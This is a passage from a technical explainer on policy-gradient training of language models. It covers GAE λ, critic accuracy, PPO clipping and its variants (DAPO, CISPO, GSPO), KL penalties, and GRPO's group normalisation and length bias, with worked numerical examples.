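| Token | Predicted value before it | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 0.5 | Weight, λ = 0 | Same weight for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
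| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The second token might be a mistake in the working that the third corrects. With λ = 0, the update pushes the mistake's probability down even though the answer succeeded. With λ = 1, it pushes the mistake's probability up, but less strongly than the correction's. With a uniform weight, it pushes both equally.

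If the critic's predictions are accurate, λ = 1 gives the slip the right weight on average, even though the weight in that column looks wrong. After the slip, 30% of continuations succeed and give the token a weight of +0.4, while 70% fail and give it −0.6. The average is −0.3, which λ = 0 assigns directly. A lower λ therefore relies less on the chance outcome of one continuation and more on the critic's estimates.

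The critic may be wrong. Suppose the true chance of success after the second token is 0.7, not 0.3. With λ = 0, the update still lowers the token's probability every time. With λ = 1, the average weight is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.1, which is correct, because the faulty prediction of 0.3 serves only as the baseline for the next token. Schulman and colleagues show that, for a given discount, λ = 1 gives an unbiased gradient however bad the value function is. Lower settings generally introduce bias unless the values are exact, and more samples can average out noise but not this bias.

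By the same baseline argument, a uniform weight and the λ = 1 weights lead to the same average update. Separate weights for each token can still reduce noise at λ = 1, so that the policy learns from fewer answers. At λ = 0, only the last token's weight contains the answer's own reward. Rewards influence the other weights only through the critic's training. The gradient claim still holds if the critic is a separate network, because its predictions affect the policy only as weights.

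For simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. Researchers training language models have mostly favoured values closer to 1. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell with each reduction in λ. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so noise is a smaller problem than bias. They also treated the whole answer as a single action, which gives every token the same weight, and REINFORCE in this form beat PPO in all their comparisons.

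Answer length complicates these comparisons. With λ = 0.95, a change in value 100 tokens later is weighted at only 0.6%, so the final reward has little effect on the advantage estimates at the start of a long answer. Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888, which preserves about 40% of the final signal across 8,192 tokens. This setting clearly outperformed λ = 1 on a set of reasoning puzzles. Earlier tests that tried nothing between 0.95 and 1 would not have shown this improvement.

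### How accurate value networks have been

*VinePPO*, first released in 2024, did much to reduce confidence in critics. Kazemnejad and colleagues took partial solutions to competition mathematics problems, had the policy finish each one 256 times, and treated the share of correct answers as the true value. The critic of a 7-billion-parameter model was inaccurate at first, and by the end of training only about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of that value. For most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data more closely.

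The critic had appeared well trained on a standard check, because its predictions explained 70 to 90% of the variation in reward. A critic can score well on this measure by predicting higher reward for easier problems, but that does not help it compare two steps in the same solution.

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the value at each step of a solution by generating nine extra continuations and averaging their rewards, instead of using a critic. This made each training iteration up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took. Better per-token weights were therefore worth the extra sampling time, even though most steps in a solution barely changed the chance of success.

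The problem remained in 2026. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often a standard critic for an 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted whether the chance of success had risen or fallen between points a tenth of an answer apart. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.99, while the critic predicted a slight rise.

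### Newer critics

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic represents values. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

In the four-token answer, the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 means the slip is 3.5 times as common in continuations that fail as in those that succeed. The TPPO critic outputs one such change per token, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. TPPO raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

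It is less clear why TPPO works so well. When only the critics were trained and the policy was held fixed, the new design identified the direction of change 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard design with the same loss. During full training, its lead over PPO's critic was larger but still modest, at 4 to 7 percentage points. Part of the benefit may come from keeping predictions between 0 and 1. An unrestricted critic can predict 1.05 and give a successful answer a negative weight even at λ = 1. In a separate test, a standard critic with bounded outputs and a matching loss improved on PPO but fell short of TPPO.

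*Start Classifying* (2026) also changes how the critic learns. Its critic spreads probability over 101 possible values, learns by classification, and passes only the mean to PPO. This raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 15.9% to 18.7%. The ordinary critic had been too optimistic about answers that were likely to fail. If the true chance of success is 0.1 and the critic predicts 0.3, a rare success gets a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.9, and each failure gets −0.3 instead of −0.1. At λ = 1 this error does not bias the average update, but it makes the many negative updates larger and the few positive ones smaller.

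Another approach is to make the critic's task easier. Venkatraman and colleagues gave it reference answers, or the other answers in the group with their rewards, while hiding them from the policy. In all four comparisons, the policy earned more reward than with an ordinary critic. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where a critic without the completed grid has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. They also tested a weighted mix of the leave-one-out baseline and an ordinary critic that gives the critic more weight as its predictions improve. The mix always beat the ordinary critic alone, but on Sudoku it did worse than the plain group average.

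All of these methods still need the final reward for each answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that most training methods for language models work this way, and leaves open whether relying more on predicted values would do better. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, provide evidence that it can. Their method takes the opening of an earlier proof and generates 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. A critic, which is the policy model itself answering a separate prompt, then scores the unfinished proofs. Each continuation's weight is its score minus the group's average, so most of these updates need no final reward.

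On olympiad-level proofs, the method passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and eventually reached 20.6%. It depended on using the critic selectively, switching to predicted values on a problem only after the critic had been accurate on that problem and the policy had solved it at least once. Learning stalled in a variant without the per-problem accuracy test. Chunks of 2,000 tokens also did worse than chunks of 10,000, which suggests that the critic could judge long stretches of reasoning but not yet short ones. The accuracy test requires the model to return to the same problems several times and finish some answers to check the critic.

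## PPO, probability ratios and clipping

The derivations so far assume that the current policy wrote the answers it learns from. That is true only for the first gradient step, which changes the parameters, so the answers then come from a slightly older policy. Developers keep training on them because generating new answers usually takes far longer than updating on existing ones. They split a large batch into mini-batches and take a step on each, or go through the same batch several times. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice. *DAPO* (2025), which documents an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 16.

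### The probability ratio

Reusing answers creates a counting problem. In the four-token example, one large step raised B's probability from 0.25 to 0.53. The new policy would sample B about half the time, but B makes up only a quarter of the old batch. For the old batch to stand in for a new one, each B must count 0.53/0.25 ≈ 2.1 times. Each A, whose probability fell from 0.60 to 0.33, must count only 0.55 times. These multipliers are probability ratios:

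$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the answers. The correction, known as importance sampling, works because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

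The left side averages over tokens from the new policy, and the right side over tokens from the old one. In code, the trainer maximises $\rho_t \hat A_t$, whose gradient is $\rho_t \hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. On the first step every ratio is 1, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient.

The correction is incomplete because it adjusts for the choice of each token but not for how likely the new policy was to write the text before it. Token-level ratios are therefore a good approximation only while the two policies are close. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the answer, but such products quickly become unmanageable. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000.

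### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to keep them close. They reported that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often caused destructively large changes. PPO instead maximises, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the bounds with the nearest bound. The clip range $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2, which gives bounds of 0.8 and 1.2. When the clipped term is the smaller of the two, the objective is flat, so the token gets no gradient. The table gives the weight on the token's log-probability gradient for an advantage of +1 or −1.

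| Advantage | Ratio 0.7 (below the bounds) | Ratio 1.1 (inside) | Ratio 1.3 (above the bounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.3 |

A token gets a gradient whenever its ratio is within the bounds, but outside them it gets one only if its probability has moved in the opposite direction from the one its advantage favors. A token with a positive advantage gets no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, because its probability has already risen far enough. If its ratio has dropped to 0.7, perhaps because updates to other tokens changed the shared parameters, it still gets a gradient that pushes it back up. A token with a negative advantage gets no gradient when its ratio is below 0.8, but still gets one when its ratio is above 1.2.

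Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided. Clipping alone would also remove the gradient from tokens whose probabilities had moved the wrong way, leaving nothing to correct them.

Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping scored 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.70 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. With neither clipping nor another penalty, the score was −0.39, and it was negative only because of one task. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so the exact ranking is weak evidence about language models.

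### What the bounds limit

The bounds are relative, so their effect depends on a token's starting probability. *DAPO* gives an example with a positive advantage and a clip range of 0.2. A token that starts at 0.01 is no longer pushed up once its probability reaches 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper bound is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the bound never takes effect. The same is true of any token that starts above about 0.83.

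*DAPO* also reports that the tokens clipped at the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. The team raised the upper bound to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8, mainly to slow the loss of entropy. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 36% to 38% with this change.

The limit also applies only within a batch. When the trainer samples new answers, the current policy becomes the old policy and every ratio returns to 1. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and gains the full 20% from each batch, its probability passes 0.5 after 22 batches. If the upper bound on the ratio is 1.28 instead of 1.2, and the token gains the full 28% each time, this takes 16 batches.

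Even within a batch, a token's probability can move past the clipping bound. A token at a ratio of 1.19 still gets a full gradient, and that step may carry it well past 1.2. Beyond the bound, its own gradient is zero, so clipping does not pull the ratio back, and updates to other tokens and the optimiser's momentum can keep moving it.

The ratio of one sampled token is a poor measure of how much the whole distribution has changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has a ratio of 2, although only one percentage point of probability has moved. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 moves nine points but gives a ratio of only 1.1. If both tokens have positive advantages, PPO stops raising the first token's probability but can keep raising the second's. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a structural flaw and proposes DPPO, which measures the change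 in the distribution instead. DPPO drops a token from the update only if its probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours and the measured change exceeds a threshold. Measuring the change exactly over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO approximates it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO still applies the same threshold to every position in an answer.

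Clipping also introduces bias because it discards part of the gradient. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested whether this bias matters when a model learns to state probabilities. In a small synthetic task, they compared one update per batch with ten, using clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.001. The predictions were nearly identical, so clipping caused no systematic distortion in this task. The result may not hold for longer answers, because the model produced only one token per answer and the errors from reusing a batch grow with answer length.

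### The full weight on a token

The clipping rule amounts to a factor $M_t$ that is either 0 or 1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, writes it out in this form. The weight on a sampled token's log-probability gradient is then

$$w_t = \rho_t \times \hat A_t \times M_t$$

with $M_t = 0$ if $\hat A_t > 0$ and $\rho_t > 1+\varepsilon$, or if $\hat A_t < 0$ and $\rho_t < 1-\varepsilon$, and $M_t = 1$ otherwise.

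The reward enters through $\hat A_t$, whose sign also determines which bound applies. In the multiplication example, each of the six correct answers had a leave-one-out advantage of about +0.29. On the first step, every token in those answers has a weight equal to that advantage. On a later step, tokens with ratios of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 have weights of 0.26, 0.31 and 0. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply the first two weights by ten and leave the third at zero. The gradient claim still holds, because the reward acts only through this weight.

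As Lambert explains, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Large systems often correct for this by multiplying by a second ratio, the training software's probability divided by the generating software's, capped at a value such as 2.

The ratio can also work against the purpose of the update. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) observes that, among tokens with positive advantages, the ratio gives the largest weights to those whose probability has already risen and the smallest to those whose probability has fallen, which it describes as a self-reinforcing loop. The upper bound keeps the loop weak, since the ratio can increase a token's weight by at most 20% before the gradient disappears. The effect is stronger on tokens whose probability has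 fallen, because a ratio of 0.3 removes 70% of the gradient that would raise it again.

When the advantage is negative, the standard rule sets no upper limit on the ratio. If a token has become five times as likely and its advantage is −1, its term in the objective is −5. Some implementations therefore add a second clip, for example at a ratio of 3.

Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, argue for controlling the product $\rho_t \hat A_t$, since it sets the size of the update. Their method gives a token no gradient when this product falls outside $[-\alpha, \alpha]$. On mathematics benchmarks, it beat PPO by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points and GRPO by 0.6 to 1.5. Unlike PPO's clipping, this rule removes the gradient from a token with a large enough advantage even on the first step, when its ratio is 1, which could discard a rare success on a hard problem.

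### Sequence-level ratios in GSPO

PPO and GRPO compute a ratio for every token, although the reward usually belongs to the whole answer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced the token ratios with a single ratio for the answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. Every token in the answer gets the weight $s_i \hat A_i$, apart from a factor for averaging, and clipping keeps or drops the answer as a whole. Liu (2025), in *Rethinking GSPO*, points out that $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios, whereas an exact importance-sampling correction would use their product.

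Ratios averaged over long answers stay close to 1, so the clipping bounds must be very narrow. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004, against 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token answer doubles in probability and the rest do not change. Then $s_i$ is about 1.0007, which is above the upper bound, so the whole answer loses its gradient if the advantage is positive. In a 10,000-token answer, the same change gives 1.00007, and the answer keeps its gradient.

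In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO clipped a share of tokens about a hundred times as large as GRPO did, yet the model learned more from the same computation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. Their theoretical argument, that a ratio based on one sample per position cannot correct the distribution, is too strong because a single weighted sample is still right on average. Their evidence of noise is better, and part of it comes from the model's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same answer were different, which made individual token ratios change sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that recorded and replayed the old choices, while GSPO trained stably without it.

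The ratio itself may contribute little to this success. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same design with sequence-level clipping, once with $s_i$ in the weight and once without. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from deciding which answers to drop. The overlap is unsurprising with bounds as narrow as those above, because multiplying by a number between 0.9997 and 1.0004 hardly changes anything.

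### Capped weights in CISPO

*MiniMax-M1* reports the opposite problem, that clipping dropped tokens the model needed. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, and the untrained model gave them low probabilities. One update could raise their ratios past the bound, and they then contributed nothing to the remaining updates on that batch, of which there were up to 15.

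The team's algorithm, CISPO, clips the ratio but keeps the gradient. It treats the clipped ratio as a fixed coefficient, so the weight becomes

$$w_t = \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}) \times \hat A_t$$

In practice, CISPO used only the upper bound. With a cap of 2 and an advantage of +1, a token with a ratio of 1.3 has a weight of 1.3, and one with a ratio of 3 has a weight of 2. PPO would give both tokens a weight of zero. CISPO therefore limits how much a token contributes to each update, but not how far repeated updates on the same batch can move its probability.

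In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched the accuracy of the *DAPO* method on competition mathematics in half as many training steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one compromise between dropping tokens and keeping them, a soft gate that gives a token full weight at a ratio of 1 and less weight as the ratio moves away from 1.

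### The KL penalty

Clipping compares the policy with its own recent past, so it can't prevent a slow drift over thousands of batches. Many developers also penalise distance from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

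The KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Trainers estimate it from the log-ratio of each sampled token, $\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$.

One option, traditional in PPO, is to subtract the penalty from the reward. If the log-ratios in an answer add up to 4 and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05, a reward of 1 becomes 0.8. Subtracting the baseline from this adjusted reward gives the advantage, as with any other reward. When all eight answers to the multiplication question are correct, their adjusted rewards can still differ, so the update favours the answers closest to the reference model.

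The other option, which GRPO uses, is to add the penalty to the loss as a separate term. This term changes the policy without being a weight set by the reward. If all eight answers are correct and their advantages are zero, the KL term still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. For one common estimate of the penalty, $\tfrac12\delta_t^2$, the total weight on a token's log-probability gradient becomes

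$$\rho_t \hat A_t M_t - \beta\,\delta_t$$

The second part contains no reward, so it does not affect the claim about the gradient. It lowers the probability of a sampled token if the policy assigns that token a higher probability than the reference model does, and raises it if the policy assigns a lower one.

The simplest estimate, $\delta_t$ itself, has the right average value and works correctly in the reward. In the loss, its gradient is the token's log-probability gradient with a constant weight of 1, which averages to zero on fresh samples by the baseline argument. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) concludes that putting this estimate in the loss is equivalent to having no penalty, apart from some added noise. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that $\tfrac12\delta_t^2$ has the wrong average value but the right gradient when the samples are fresh.

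GRPO uses a third estimate, $e^{-\delta_t} - 1 + \delta_t$. Its value is right on average, but its gradient is that of the divergence with the two models' roles swapped. The difference is small when the models nearly agree. But if the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.25, the penalty contributes a weight of about $5.5\beta$ with $\tfrac12\delta_t^2$ and $249\beta$ with GRPO's estimate.

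Many recent projects have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* leaves it out because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and *MiniMax-M1* has no KL term either. Lambert notes that PPO and GRPO often run with only one gradient step per batch, in which case clipping does nothing and the KL penalty, if there is one, is the main restraint on the policy.

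## GRPO and rewards normalised within a group

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps PPO's clipped objective but replaces the critic with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They wanted to avoid the extra memory a critic needs. They also noted that a reward model usually scores only the last token, which can make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

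### The algorithm

For each prompt, the trainer samples $G$ answers, obtains their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and computes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$. The trainer then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

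where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. On the first step after sampling, the weight on a token's log-probability gradient is $\hat A_i / (G|y_i|)$, plus the part from the KL penalty.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. It made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The rewards came from a learned reward model. Training on about 144,000 questions raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on school mathematics problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. The team also tried a version that scores every reasoning step, normalises these scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from that point onward.

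Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem and a checker scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

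| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Size of update (σ) | Size without division (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Some formulas use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$. *SPPO* (2026) does this, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller.

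The last two columns come from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that for 0/1 rewards, leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and division by length, GRPO's update for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

Here $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. If the trainer subtracts the mean but does not divide by $\sigma$, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. An evenly split group produces the largest update with or without the division, but dividing reduces the difference in update size between an evenly split group and a lopsided one.

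Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of reward differences. If a reward model gives seven answers 0.70 and one answer 0.71, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer of eight. GRPO reinforces it just as strongly when the 0.01 difference is noise in the reward model.

### Groups with equal rewards

As with a leave-one-out baseline, a group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty. The standard deviation is then zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator. For 0/1 rewards and a success rate $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers earn the same reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, this is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5 but 66% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95.

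Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of prompts would produce no update with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. They call 11.2% of the problems silent at any group size because the model solved them either never or always in its 64 attempts. This claim is too strong, since a model that fails a problem 64 times may still solve it once in 1,000 attempts.

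*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This reduces the number of updates needed but requires more generation.

The gradient can also be tiny before anyone draws a sample. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient of the expected reward $V(x)$ for a prompt satisfies

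$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the output length, $\gamma$ bounds how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. If nearly everything the policy writes earns the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is poor and a much better answer exists. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations does not have this problem.

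In three of seven text-generation datasets, Razin and colleagues found many prompts with low rewards and almost no variation in reward. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these prompts. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not help enough, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand did help. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts led to 96% of the reward reached after fine-tuning on all of them. The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, but the theorem holds for models of any size.

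A similar bound holds for PPO, but neither bound applies directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Dividing the right-hand side by $\sigma(x)$ leaves $\sigma(x)^{-1/3}$, which grows as the standard deviation shrinks. Suppose one logit controls a success rate of 0.001. The slope of the expected reward is then about 0.001, and dividing it by the standard deviation of 0.032 raises it to 0.032. But in a group of eight, all the answers are wrong 99.2% of the time, so GRPO's average update is only 0.0026. Division therefore helps with rare successes only when the group is large enough to contain one.

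### The arcsine objective

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the quantity that training raises. In a large group with 0/1 rewards, $\bar R$ is close to $p$ and $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting $p$ does not affect the average, so the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

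The last step holds because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Plain REINFORCE raises the average of $p$ over all prompts, while GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Statisticians have long used this function to make the sampling noise of a proportion roughly equal at every value of $p$.

The two objectives can conflict. Raising a success rate from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02 to the arcsine objective, while raising one from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.083. Because all prompts share the model's parameters, an update might produce the second gain while lowering the success rate on another problem from 0.50 to 0.47, which would raise the arcsine objective but reduce average accuracy.

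The effect is milder with groups of practical size. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives an exact formula for any group size. For eight answers, the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is 1.86 when $p$ is 0.5 and rises to at most 2.65 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The large-group formula gives 2 at the midpoint and has no upper limit. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 answers to produce 95% of the large-group update at a success rate of 0.5, but 69 answers at 0.05.

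They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts with difficulties drawn from Big-Math, each with a single parameter that sets its success rate. With groups of eight, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update with division by $\sigma$ and 14.3% without it. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without. Some of this second gap may come from step size alone, because $\sigma$ is at least twice $\sigma^2$ in a mixed group. A higher learning rate for the undivided version might narrow it.

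### Surrogate rewards

Davis and Recht generalise the arcsine result. They show that if the weight on an answer depends only on whether it is right and on how many of the others are right, the average update is the gradient of some function of $p$, which is the objective for that choice of weights. The table gives these objectives for large groups and the weight each places on a small gain in $p$.

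| Method | Quantity raised | Weight at p = 0.05 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE or RLOO | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the average right answer | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Dividing by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Training for one success in 8 attempts | $1-(1-p)^8$ | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

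The third row qualifies the earlier finding that REINFORCE and fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers differ only in step length. If the trainer averages over the correct answers to each prompt separately, the difference in step length varies by prompt, so no single learning rate can compensate for it.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, use this reading to design objectives. A developer chooses any smooth function $F(p)$ to maximise and multiplies GRPO's advantages by $F'(\hat p)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers in the group. The same method can find the objective behind an existing weighting. For example, some developers multiply GRPO's updates by $1-\hat p$ to concentrate on hard problems, which the paper shows is equivalent to raising $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The second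 term is largest at a success rate of 0.5, so it favours keeping some probability on answers that the checker marks wrong. Training more often on prompts of a certain difficulty also changes the objective (*Prompts Live on an Arc*, 2026).

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. All of them increase with $p$, so a model that could solve every problem would reach the same end point under each. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies by task. The comparison is sound for the end point, but real training runs stop well before it, and the weights then determine which problems the model has improved on.

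### Dr. GRPO and answer length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both of GRPO's divisions bias training. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but omits both divisions, which makes it equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor.

GRPO divides by answer length, so each token in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. REINFORCE would give each token a weight of −1 in both cases. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short right answers more than long ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

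While DeepSeek was training its reasoning model R1-Zero with GRPO, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept growing even after the reward began to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, this growth was much smaller and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter, while accuracy held up. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the direction of the change matches the calculation.

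The bias also predates GRPO. All five open-source PPO implementations the team examined divided by answer length, although PPO's original formula does not. The team suspects that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

Their second objection is that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. The arcsine result shows that these questions do get more weight than they have in the gradient of average accuracy. They still produce smaller updates than questions the model answers correctly about half the time.

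### Overconfidence on chance outcomes
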